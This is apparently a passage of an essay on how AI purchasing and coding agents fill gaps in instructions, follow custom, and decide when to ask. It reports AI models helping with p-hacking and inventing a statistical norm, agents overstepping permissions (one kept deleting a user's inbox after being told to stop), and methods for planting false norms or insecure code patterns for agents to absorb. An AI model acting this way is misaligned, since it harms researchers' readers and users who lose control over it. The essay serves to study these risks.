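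The same problem has appeared in business. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale (2026)* describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. In several sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as leaving out data from unfavourable days.

Models resist blatant requests better than ambiguous ones. Kawahara and Iwase (2026), in *生成AIは研究不正をどこまで拒否するのか* ("How far does generative AI refuse research misconduct?"), made two requests of three chatbots, 30 times each. One was to find outliers to delete so that a p-value of 0.077 would become significant. Deleting outliers after the fact to get a result can count as falsifying data. The other request was for optional stopping, which means adding participants, testing after each one, and stopping as soon as the result becomes significant. This was once routine, but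 it produces false findings because every extra test is another chance for the p-value to fall below 0.05 by luck.

| Chatbot | Deleted outliers or explained how | Found a stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 10 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Gemini (3 Flash) | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The chatbots nearly always added a warning, even when they did what the user wanted. A student could easily conclude that the method was acceptable with a caveat. Gemini also justified some deletions with a custom that doesn't exist, describing a cutoff of 2.2 standard deviations as standard in science. Kawahara and Iwase used free accounts in March 2026, so paying users of newer models may get different answers.

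### Three filters

Optional stopping is a good test case for any policy on bad customs. A researcher might ask an AI agent to "add participants until it's significant, like everyone in my field does". The practice breaks no general law, was common for decades, and harms the readers, patients and other researchers who rely on the result.

The law is one possible filter on community practice. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They want the law to place duties directly on the agents. They worry most about a government staffed by AI "henchmen" that carry out unlawful orders more readily than human officials would. Holding the people behind an agent liable may not be enough there, because legal immunities often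 protect governments and officials. They answer the old objection that nobody can translate law into code by noting that models can now read and reason about ordinary legal texts.

This filter works well against biased hiring, which is illegal however many employers do it. But an agent may still break the law without noticing. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and Müller, 2025) tests for this with harmless-looking requests that an agent can carry out either lawfully or unlawfully under EU law. It also tests whether adding the relevant legislation to the prompt improves compliance.

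But a legal filter would not exclude optional stopping. It would also have been little help with estate agents' commissions before the verdict, when the practice was widespread and its legality was disputed. For the tugs, the result depends on what "the law" covers. If it means statutes with definite rules, the filter would not exclude the practice of going without radios. If it includes the general duty to take reasonable care, the agent has to make the same judgement that Hand made, and the filter becomes much less clear.

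A narrower policy is to refuse only clear harms and otherwise do as the principal asks. This keeps refusals rare and leaves most decisions with the person responsible for them. Claude's answers to Kawahara and Iwase fit this policy, since it always refused to delete outliers but usually agreed to optional stopping. The policy fails when a practice does a little harm to many people. One false finding seldom hurts anyone visibly, but an agent that helps thousands of researchers can add many false findings to the literature. Insecure code poses the same problem, because a missing check looks harmless until somebody exploits it.

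Under the "exemplary professional test" in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for how it differs from a human. Such a professional does careful work even when nobody will check it, reports honestly what she did, and does not harm or deceive third parties for a client.

Applying the test produces the best response to the researcher. A good statistician would suggest a sequential design rather than run the analysis as asked or simply refuse. Such a design lets researchers look at the data repeatedly and sets a stricter threshold to allow for it. If the data were already collected, she would insist on reporting how the researcher had decided when to stop. Similarly, a good estate agent would have told sellers what the buyer's agent received and what they could negotiate,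 long before the practice came before a jury, and a good tug master would have had the radio repaired.

One objection to this test is that a model may confuse what good professionals do with what ordinary ones do, because it learned both from the same text. The test would then end up applying ordinary custom. Evidence from auditing is fairly encouraging. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026), nine models estimated account balances for a human auditor. In each case, the client's documents supported only half of its explanation for a low figure. Someone then disputed the model's estimate without offering new evidence. When the client's finance chief asked for a lower figure, the models reduced a correct estimate in only 2 of 371 trials. Human auditors in earlier experiments had often given way to clients. The models seem to have followed the profession's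 written standards rather than the way auditors tend to behave under pressure, although the pressure in Wang's messages was mild.

The models agreed much less where the standards leave room for judgement. When the client hinted at a job for the auditor, which the profession's ethics code treats as a threat to independence, eight of the nine models often referred the matter to someone more senior. When the auditor's own boss hinted at a promotion, the code left the response largely to the accountant. The three GPT-6 models referred that case to someone more senior in 72% of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. So the exemplary professional is least predictable where written standards don't settle the question, and a firm that switches models may get different professional judgement.

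## Choosing to act, ask or stop

Even a lawful practice that the whole trade follows may not be what a particular owner wants. A court in a similar position usually supplies the ordinary term, but it can instead supply a term that one side will dislike or refuse to enforce the agreement. Either alternative gives people a reason to be clearer next time. Unlike a court, an AI agent can usually ask the owner before it acts.

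### Defaults that make people speak

In a 1989 article, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner defended penalty defaults, which fill gaps in a contract against the better-informed party to push it to share what it knows. Arbel and Hoffman list the article among the classic treatments of gaps in contracts. Its main example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill's crankshaft had broken, and the millers paid carriers to take it to engineers who needed it as the pattern for a new one. The carriers delivered it several days late, the mill stood idle, and the millers sued for lost profits. The court held that they could recover only losses that arise naturally from a delay or that both sides had in mind when they made the contract. The lost profits did not qualify, because a miller might well own a spare shaft and these millers had not told the carriers that they had none.

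Suppose a late delivery would cost each of nine shippers $100 and a tenth shipper $10,000. If the carrier owed everyone's full loss, a late delivery would cost it $1,090 on average. It would have to spread that cost over all ten shippers, and it wouldn't know which parcel to hurry. Under the rule in *Hadley*, the tenth shipper can't recover her unusual loss unless she tells the carrier about it in advance. Once she does, the carrier can take more care with her parcel and charge her for it.

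She may still keep quiet if the carrier has no competitors and would use the information to overcharge her. Scholars also disagree about whether penalty defaults exist. Eric Posner argued in 2006 that contract law contains none, and the result in *Hadley* does not depend on one, since nine of the ten shippers might choose that rule anyway.

A developer could build a penalty default into a purchasing agent by setting the spending limit to zero until the owner chooses one. No owner wants a limit of zero, so she would soon enter a figure, but only if she knew about the rule. If the agent buys nothing without telling her, she will find out only when the goods don't arrive. The agent should therefore tell her about the zero limit as soon as it receives the order, which amounts to asking for a figure.

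### Agreements too vague to enforce

In *Sun Printing v. Remington Paper* (1923), a newspaper publisher had agreed to buy 1,000 tons of paper a month until the end of 1920. The contract fixed the price only for the first four months. After that, the two sides had to agree on each new price and how long it would last, and the price could not exceed what a Canadian exporter charged large customers. The seller refused to continue, and New York's highest court ruled that it did not have to. Judge Cardozo thought the price limit might have supplied a price, but the contract did not fix how long each price would apply.

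Under such a rule, both sides lose the deal if they leave too much open, so both have a reason to finish the contract. But a seller who regrets the bargain after prices rise may be tempted to misuse the rule by searching the contract for a missing term to get out of the deal. Under modern American sales law, courts can supply a missing price, but they still rarely supply a missing quantity. Ayres and Gertner describe this as a default quantity of zero, and explain that the parties can easily name a quantity themselves, while a court would struggle to work one out years later.

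An agent that declines to act on a vague instruction does much less damage than a court that declines to enforce a contract. The owner can clarify the instruction in a minute and still have her chicken by Friday. But each refusal takes some of her attention, and since every instruction is incomplete, an agent that refused all incomplete instructions would be useless.

### When a question is worth its cost

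The agent should ask when *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that its best guess is wrong, *L* is the loss from a wrong guess, and *c* is the loss from interrupting the owner.

Suppose 10% of owners who order chicken want something unusual. For illustration, suppose also that the agent is as accurate as the models were on Arbel and Hoffman's hidden contract terms, where they recovered 93.6% of the usual terms and 59.8% of the unusual ones. The chance of an error is then 0.9 × 0.064 + 0.1 × 0.402, or about 9.8%. If the wrong chicken costs the restaurant $400, guessing has an expected loss of about $39, so it is well worth asking a question that takes $5 of the owner's time. If a mistake would cost less than about $51, the agent should order without asking. These error rates come from written contracts and may be quite different for kitchens. The calculation also assumes that the owner's answer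 settles what to order.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of the rule. The agent first estimates the value of the best action it could take now. It then estimates the value of the best action after each answer the user might give, and averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of the question is this average minus the first estimate, and the agent asks when that value exceeds the cost of asking. In the chicken order, a reliable answer removes an expected loss of *pL*, so the general rule reduces to the simple one.

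This approach takes account of the stakes, unlike the common method of asking whenever a model's confidence falls below a fixed level. Dong and colleagues tested it on flight booking, online shopping and a guessing game in which a correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis 10. In the game, the same degree of doubt can justify a question about a disease but not about an animal. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

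A question is also pointless if no answer could change what the agent does. *Proactive Service Agents*, a 2026 paper on when assistants should offer help, formalizes this by giving a question positive information value only if the answer could change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its options. If the owner must have chicken on Friday and the only open supplier has only thighs, the agent has no reason to ask about the cut.

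*p* is the hardest number to obtain, because an agent may be confident and wrong. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested three language models on documents that give common words a special meaning, as contracts often do. Without the definition, the models made stable errors on these words, and their confidence was not a reliable sign of whether they were wrong. With the definition, the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rose from 70% to 97% on a set of invented questions. If "chicken" has a special meaning in this kitchen, the agent may calculate that *p* is close to zero and never ask. A developer should therefore estimate *p* from the agent's past mistakes with similar orders rather than from how sure it seems.

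### Whether agents notice what is missing

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether coding agents can tell a complete request from an incomplete one. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 reports of real software problems, leaving out important details. Each agent received either the full report or the short one and could question a simulated user who had the full text. In the prompt, the researchers either mentioned neutrally that the agent could ask questions or insisted that questions were critical to success. An agent that guessed at random whether its report was complete would be right half the time.

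| Model | Prompt | Asked about a complete report | Failed to ask about an incomplete one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 46% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 0% | 100% |

Strong encouragement raised the overall accuracy of four of the six models tested, for example from 74% to 89% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 60% to 76% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. But only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Llama asked about nearly everything and its accuracy stayed close to chance, while Qwen never asked. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the shortened reports omitted more technical detail than incomplete reports from real users usually do.

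Newer agents still ask too little, especially about limits on what they may do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 computer tasks, making each one vague or incomplete in its goal, background information or constraints. It tested five models in four harnesses, over 20,160 runs. With full instructions, agents finished the task and respected every constraint in 76.5% of runs. When the instructions omitted a constraint, agents still finished 77.5% of the time, but none of those runs respected all the constraints. This standard is severe, because it holds agents to rules that nobody told them. But the result shows why a missing prohibition is so easy to overlook, since an agent can finish the task without knowing about the prohibition but gets stuck if it doesn't know what to produce. Similarly, in AuthorizationBench, agents that overstepped and asked the user a question mostly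 asked too late.

How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model itself. Across the incomplete tasks, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A restaurant owner who wants an agent to ask more questions might therefore achieve this by changing the harness.

### What asking gains

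In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions. All six models then solved significantly more of the shortened problems than they did without asking, with relative gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the performance it had with full reports, while Llama recovered 54%. The simulated user was probably more patient and better informed than a real one.

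Huang and colleagues did not answer their agents' questions, so they estimated the gains from asking by assuming that an agent that asked would then do as well as it did with full instructions. On this assumption, the questions the agents asked would raise the success rate by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing but only 3.2 when a constraint was missing. The second figure is low mainly because the agents seldom asked about constraints, so it doesn't show that answers about constraints would be useless.

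*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks that they could finish only by asking several good questions. Each task contained three to five obstacles, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks with full information, but only 39.3% when it had to decide for itself what to ask. On the programming tasks its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%, which was still the best of the four models. Agents often could not see an obstacle until they had started work. When Claude could read the database task but not explore the database, the share of obstacles it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

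Trinh and colleagues excluded gaps that an agent could fill by guessing or searching, so their results apply to things only the owner knows, such as a private budget. The results don't show that an agent should ask which cut of chicken to buy when it can tell from ten approved orders.

Many gaps are of this second kind. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted a requirement that later proved necessary. But the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project. In the 2025 experiment, Claude models explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and learned nearly as much as Qwen 3 Coder did with six.

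Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either. In an example from Liu and colleagues, payments in an online shop keep timing out, and the user tells an agent to add a feature that retries them. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost. Retrying would charge those customers twice. Asking "Should I retry failed payments?" would not help, because the user would say yes. The agent has to read the records and tell the user what they show.

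An early answer is usually more useful than a late one, but how quickly it loses its usefulness depends on the task. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at fixed points in their work, whether or not they had asked for it. On one set of short tasks with an unclear goal, agents without the answer succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. This rose to 78% when the answer came a tenth of the way through, but only to 50% when it came at 30%. From 70% onwards, the answer made no difference. That result covers only 18 combinations of model and task. In a set of programming tasks, an answer about the goal still raised success from 46% to 71% when it came 90% of the way through. The chicken order is more like the short tasks, because an answer about the cut is little use once the supplier's van has left.

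In 300 other sessions, Gulati and colleagues let the agents choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Counting unnecessary questions

A test that only rewards finding gaps would give top marks to an agent that asks about everything. Trinh and colleagues prevent this with a score called Ask-F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that concern a real obstacle) with recall (the share of the obstacles that it asks about). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If a task has five obstacles and an agent asks 50 questions to resolve four of them, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so it scores about 14.5%. No model in their tests did well on both measures.

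Another method is to include complete requests and count how many of them the agent asks about. *CONTRA* (2026) does this with 80 fully specified programming tasks alongside 419 incomplete ones. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask more selectively, found that methods that ask about vague instructions at similar rates can differ substantially in how accurately they tell vague instructions from clear ones, so the rate of asking is not enough to judge an agent by. The scoring guide in *LHAW* (2026) also lowers an agent's score for repeating a question, asking about something the instruction already states, or asking three or more questions that bring little improvement.

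None of these measures accounts for the stakes. A needless question about a $30,000 freezer takes the owner the same few seconds as one about parsley, but a missed question about the freezer costs her far more. To judge how well her agent asks, an owner should weight each missed question by the loss it caused.

### When people approve too readily

The calculation for the chicken order assumed that the owner's answer would be right. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how people without a software background respond when an agent asks for approval. In August 2026, 113 participants supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the user's request, including buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages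 and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to each participant, including all seven that overstepped. The third group set standing rules before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

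The group with standing rules blocked the fewest overstepping actions, about 40%, compared with 54% in the group with the AI reviewer and 60% in the group that decided case by case. After adjustment, the standing-rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the case-by-case group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and the AI reviewer was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

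The rules were weak mostly because participants put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two unwanted actions without blocking any useful ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Standing rules cut requests from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control.

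Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and under agency law an informed approval gives permission that the original request did not. No real money or messages were at stake, either. Yan's comparison can't show why participants with standing rules approved more, since they saw only the actions their own rules had sent back to them. Still, even the most careful group approved 40% of the overstepping actions, so a user's "yes" is weaker evidence than it seems.

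Suppose the agent shows the owner a draft order and she approves two out of every three wrong drafts without noticing the mistake, roughly the rate at which the third group approved overstepping actions. Asking then prevents only a third of the expected $39 loss, or about $13. That still justifies the $5 cost of asking, but a mistake must now cost about $153, up from $51, for asking to break even. The agent can get a better answer by asking "Thighs or whole birds?" instead of "Shall I place this order?", because the owner can't answer the first without thinking about the cut.

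### Choices short of asking

An agent can often limit the damage from a mistake without interrupting anyone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a scale of delegated authority that runs from making a recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to changing things directly. The purchasing agent can move down this scale when it is unsure. It might reserve the chicken without paying, or place an order that the supplier will cancel free of charge until Thursday noon. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown before the action runs, during which the user can cancel.

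The agent can also act and state its assumption, as in "I've ordered thighs, as in your last ten orders. You can change this until noon on Thursday." Suppose reading this note costs the owner $1 of attention, she catches 70% of mistakes in time, and a correction is free. Suppose also that the error rate is still 9.8%, and that asking her costs $5 and establishes what she wants. The expected costs are as follows.

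| Cost of an uncorrected mistake | Order and say nothing | Order and state the assumption | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.98 | $1.29 | $5 |
| $100 | $9.78 | $3.93 | $5 |
| $400 | $39.12 | $12.74 | $5 |

On these invented figures, the agent should say nothing if a wrong assumption would cost less than about $15, state the assumption if it would cost between $15 and about $136, and ask if it would cost more. If the owner never reads the notes, stating the assumption is no better than saying nothing.

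Sometimes the owner doesn't answer in time, and the agent must act on its best guess or do nothing. If an empty kitchen on Friday would cost $1,500 in lost dinners, the agent should order thighs and accept an expected loss of $39. If a supplier offers a year's contract that expires tonight, a wrong choice might cost $20,000. At the same error rate, the expected loss is nearly $2,000, so the agent should let the offer go unless it is worth more than that. This comparison applies only if the owner has given the agent power to sign contracts, which it can't assume because she hasn't replied.

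The owner also needs a reliable way to stop the agent. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Purchases above a set amount should therefore require a code that only the owner can enter, so that the agent can't complete them by misreading instructions. An agent that stops partway should also leave things in a usable state. If it is changing suppliers, it should keep Friday's existing order until the new supplier has confirmed, and tell the owner which order still stands.

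## Checking how agents change the practices they follow

Every order that an agent bases on custom, whether or not it asks first, adds to the record of what restaurants order. Under the UCC, a practice counts as a usage because people regularly observe it. Once agents place most of the orders, they may produce much of that regularity themselves, which would make it poor evidence of what restaurant owners want or expect of one another.

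### How a guess becomes a custom

Suppose that in another city 60 of every 100 restaurant owners want whole birds and 40 want thighs. Agents built on a popular model happen to order thighs whenever an owner writes only "chicken". Most owners who wanted whole birds accept the thighs, because their chefs can cook them and complaining takes time. A wholesaler notices the trend and changes its order form so that "chicken" means thighs unless the buyer picks something else. The next agent to look into local practice finds the form and the sales records, and takes them as evidence that thighs are customary, though the first agents were only guessing.

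If a share *q* of owners want thighs, and agents place a share *a* of the orders and always choose thighs, then thighs make up (1 − *a*)*q* + *a* of all orders. With *q* at 40%, thighs reach 58% of orders when agents place 30% of them, and 88% when agents place 80%. Thighs become the majority of recorded orders once agents place more than a sixth of them, although no owner has changed her mind. This assumes that nobody corrects the agents and that people who order for themselves get what they want.

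An agent that keeps proper records can recognise its own past guesses about one restaurant. Repeated guesses are harder to spot across a city. If the same model placed the orders for 50 restaurants, those orders are closer to one guess repeated 50 times, but they look like 50 separate decisions.

A court can then make the practice harder to avoid. *The Limits of Expanded Choice* (Goetz and Scott, 1985) describes how a trade practice becomes an implied term for all similar transactions once a court has relied on it to settle a dispute. That may overstate the effect, since a later court can hear new evidence about the trade. But a wholesaler's lawyer would cite the earlier decision, and owners who want whole birds would have to say so explicitly.

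### Why standard terms are hard to replace

Goetz and Scott's 1985 article challenges a view they had helped to popularise, that implied terms don't burden unusual parties because anyone who dislikes a term can write a different one. They accept that a standard term has real advantages, since it has survived many deals, people know its defects, and everyone reads it in much the same way. But these advantages also discourage people from trying anything new.

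A court may misread the new wording by treating a clause meant to replace the usual term as an addition to it, or the reverse. In a 1975 case, a contract let the seller pass on rising costs up to a ceiling. When costs rose far more than anyone had foreseen, the seller asked the court to excuse it from performing. The court refused because it took the ceiling to mean that the seller had accepted the risk of larger increases.

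Whoever invents better wording bears the risk of testing it, while competitors can copy the result for free. A term also gets part of its value from other people using it. Goetz and Scott compare this to an outdated shopping district, where each shop stays because the others do, even though a better site exists. In the early 1980s, a small software company called Soft-Link defended its convoluted licence by saying its wording was similar to that of Digital Research, which had not been "sued out of business".

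They don't conclude that standard terms do more harm than good. Gennaioli, Perotti and Ponzetto (2014), in *Standardized Enforcement*, find a similar trade-off in a mathematical model where biased judges distort contract enforcement. A standard contract reduces the distortion and increases trade, but it crowds out open-ended contracts and so slows the development of the law.

AI agents make unusual wording easy to write, but this solves only part of the problem. If wholesalers stop stocking whole birds because agents seldom order them, an owner can ask for one clearly and still not get it.

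### When tolerance becomes a precedent

People may also become less tolerant if others treat their tolerance as agreement. Bernstein's grain buyer, for example, had a reason to refuse late deliveries if a court might hold his patience against him. Some scholars call this the "rigidity effect" (Benoliel, 2019, *The Course of Performance Doctrine in Commercial Contracts*).

Ben-Shahar (1999), in *Rights Eroding by Past Breach*, asks whether people are worse off when they can lose a right by not enforcing it. Suppose it costs someone $100 to enforce a right. If the right can't erode, the other side can take up to $100 from her without provoking a lawsuit. If her silence would also cost her $30 later, she will sue over anything above $70. The other side then takes $70 now and $30 later, still $100 in total. The risk of erosion makes her stricter, but her total loss still depends only on the cost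 of enforcement. Ben-Shahar treats this result as a benchmark that rests on simplifying assumptions. A rule about erosion can matter if it changes what enforcement costs or what people must know before they can object.

Businesses often try to stop their conduct from changing their contracts. Benoliel examined 1,550 commercial contracts filed with the US securities regulator and found that 80.06% allowed changes only in writing. These clauses tended to appear alongside related ones, such as clauses against waiver, which he takes as a sign that the parties chose them deliberately. But lawyers who copy long standard forms would produce the same pattern. The count also doesn't measure change over time, so it can't show that parties tightened their drafting in response to courts. These clauses don't always work, either. In *Teva v. Perrigo* (2024), a federal court in New York held that parties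 can waive a requirement of signed changes through their conduct, according to the American law firm Benesch.

An owner whose agent treats every uncorrected order as a precedent is in the same position as Bernstein's grain buyer. If the agent orders fillets she would happily cook once, she has to object or risk getting them every week. Based on Ben-Shahar's argument, one remedy may be to make objecting easier. The agent could offer two buttons with each delivery, "fine this time" and "do this from now on", and count only the second as a lasting preference.

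### Conventions among language models

In the thighs example, the agents never dealt with each other. Agents that do interact can settle on a shared practice that none of them favoured at the start. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) showed this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They took 24 copies of a language model and repeatedly paired two at random. Each picked a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only the results of its own last five rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group.

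With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use one letter. Groups of 200 agents did too. The choice of letter was biased, even for models with no initial preference. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time in their first round, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third round, a bias had appeared. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, the same history led to Q only 45.1% of the time. Differences like this pushed groups towards M, and testing a single agent with no history would have missed them.

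Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn a settled convention. In experiments with people, this threshold was about 25% of the group. Among the models, it ranged from 2%, or about one agent in a group of 48, to 67%. A convention was harder to overturn when the model was biased towards it.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have been repeating what they had read about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most recognised a coordination game and knew that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted how the group would converge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that knowing the game doesn't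 tell an agent which letter to choose, and that an agent following a memorised script would have no reason to abandon a settled letter when a minority pushed another. Their reply is convincing on the group bias and the tipping points, but less so on why the groups agreed at all. Whether agents agree from memory or by adjusting to each other makes little difference to someone deploying them, because the record looks the same.

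In later experiments, the size of a group affected which convention it adopted. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested four models on eleven pairs of words. To study large groups, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated agents with those probabilities. Interaction could strengthen a model's preference, create one or reverse it. Individual Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, every group that agreed settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) concludes from these results that whether such a convention counts as a norm can depend on the size of the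 group, the model and the options.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) repeated the naming game with 12 open models. Ten usually formed a convention and two never did. The ten agreed quickly, mainly because copies of a model start with the same preferences among the names. When he showed each agent the names in a different order, seven of the eight models he retested still always agreed, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Irrelevant details could also decide the result. For example, Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's character in a sentence, but in none when it used a table.

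The tipping points Bin Tareaf found also differed from the human ones. In seven models, the smallest minority that overturned a convention in at least half the runs was 20%, 30% or 40% of the group, and in two others even 40% was not enough. He tested only certain sizes, so some true thresholds may be lower and could fall within the human range of 21% to 25%.

A city's agents will probably run on more than one model. In the mixed groups that *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) tested, the stronger model's convention took over. Large groups don't seem to be a safeguard either. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured three models in groups of 20 to 500 and found that the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly as group size increased.

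All these games reward agents for agreeing on an arbitrary choice, but the choice between thighs and whole birds matters to a kitchen. Purchasing agents also have principals who can correct them. The most relevant result is the shared starting preferences that Bin Tareaf found, because agents have these before they play any game. Thousands of copies of one model will make the same guess about what "chicken" means even if they never exchange a message.

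### Planted norms

Someone who would profit from a practice can try to create it. Flint Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could steer the norms of a group of agents by injecting text into what they read, and *Indirect tipping* (2026) treats committed agents as a way to attack such groups. A supplier could use a simpler method. Suppose a wholesaler with too much frozen chicken publishes a "buyers' guide", a few sample contracts and some forum posts, all stating that restaurants in the city accept frozen birds.

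None of this text tells the agent to do anything, so a filter that looks for malicious instructions may let it through. OpenAI's rule that outside documents carry no authority doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent is using the guide as evidence, not obeying it. False statements about local norms often misled the models that Arif and colleagues tested.

People can also plant a practice through conduct. Since coding agents copy insecure patterns from the code around them, an attacker could contribute several harmless-looking changes that all omit the same safety check, then wait for an agent to treat the omission as the project's style.

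An agent can protect itself by counting independent sources instead of documents. If 38 of 50 pages about frozen chicken come from one wholesaler with an obvious interest, those 38 pages count as one source. Completed purchases by unconnected restaurants are better evidence than statements about what restaurants do, because they are more expensive to fake. The agent should also be more suspicious when the alleged custom favours whoever supplied the evidence.

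### Conformity and criticism

Some researchers give conformity a much larger role than filling gaps in instructions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, bases good conduct on fitting the context. An assistant that writes comedy should behave differently from one that handles customer complaints, and no single list of values determines what suits both. The theory has much in common with Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal that a robot should learn how the people around it would judge its actions. The paper's acknowledgements credit Gillian Hadfield as critical to most of its ideas.

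The obvious objection is that if good conduct means fitting the context, nobody has grounds to criticise the context. By that standard, a cook who refuses to chop salad on the raw-chicken board is behaving inappropriately if everyone else in the kitchen does it.

A defender can reply that people belong to several communities at once. The kitchen is also part of a city with a health code and a profession with standards of hygiene, so the cook can appeal to those. Most communities also have accepted ways of complaining, so criticism can itself be appropriate. This reply works when a wider community already rejects the practice. But it doesn't explain why the wider community should take priority, and it doesn't help when every community involved shares the same bad habit.

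Agents make the objection stronger. People who conform to a practice are at least following something that other people do and can defend. Once agents have produced most of the practice, a new agent that conforms is mainly agreeing with earlier copies of itself. That is harmless if the group has settled on the letter M. But in the city where most owners want whole birds, agents keep delivering the wrong cut and can cite local custom to justify it. Criticism has to be based on things outside the practice, namely what the owners want and how other people are affected.

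### Checks that a deployer can run

A company that deploys purchasing agents can look for these problems in its own records. Whenever an agent fills a gap, it should log the instruction, the choice, the evidence it relied on and whether anyone reviewed the result. The company can then draw a random sample and ask the owners what they had wanted, before showing them what the agent chose, because people tend to approve whatever they are shown. If 12 of 200 sampled choices are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3.5% and 10%.

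The average can hide how often the agent fails owners with unusual wishes, who matter most here. Suppose 180 of the 200 owners wanted the usual thing and the agent got 176 of them right, while 20 wanted something unusual and it got 8 right. It was right 92% of the time overall but overrode 60% of the unusual wishes. The company should report that second figure separately. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate, so it should also sample more heavily among owners who have corrected the agent before. If unusual orders become rarer after the agents arrive, the company should find out whether tastes have changed or owners have given up asking.

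When the company gathers evidence of local practice, it should count only choices that a person made or knowingly approved, just as an agent should with one restaurant's past orders. In the city where 60% of owners want whole birds, counting only the orders that people placed themselves would give the correct 40% for thighs, as long as those people have the same preferences as the owners who use agents. Such evidence will become scarce as agents place more of the orders, and an order form with thighs already selected will also influence people. The company can gather more evidence by asking a few randomly chosen owners an open question with no preset answer. If a question takes $5 worth of an owner's time, asking about 2% of orders costs an average of 10 cents per order across all orders.

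Agents need to be tested in groups as well as individually, because Flint Ashery and colleagues found biases that appear only in groups. Before releasing a new model, the company can let many copies trade with simulated suppliers and see whether they drift towards a practice that no owner requested. It should try several group sizes, because a result for 24 agents may not hold for 1,000.

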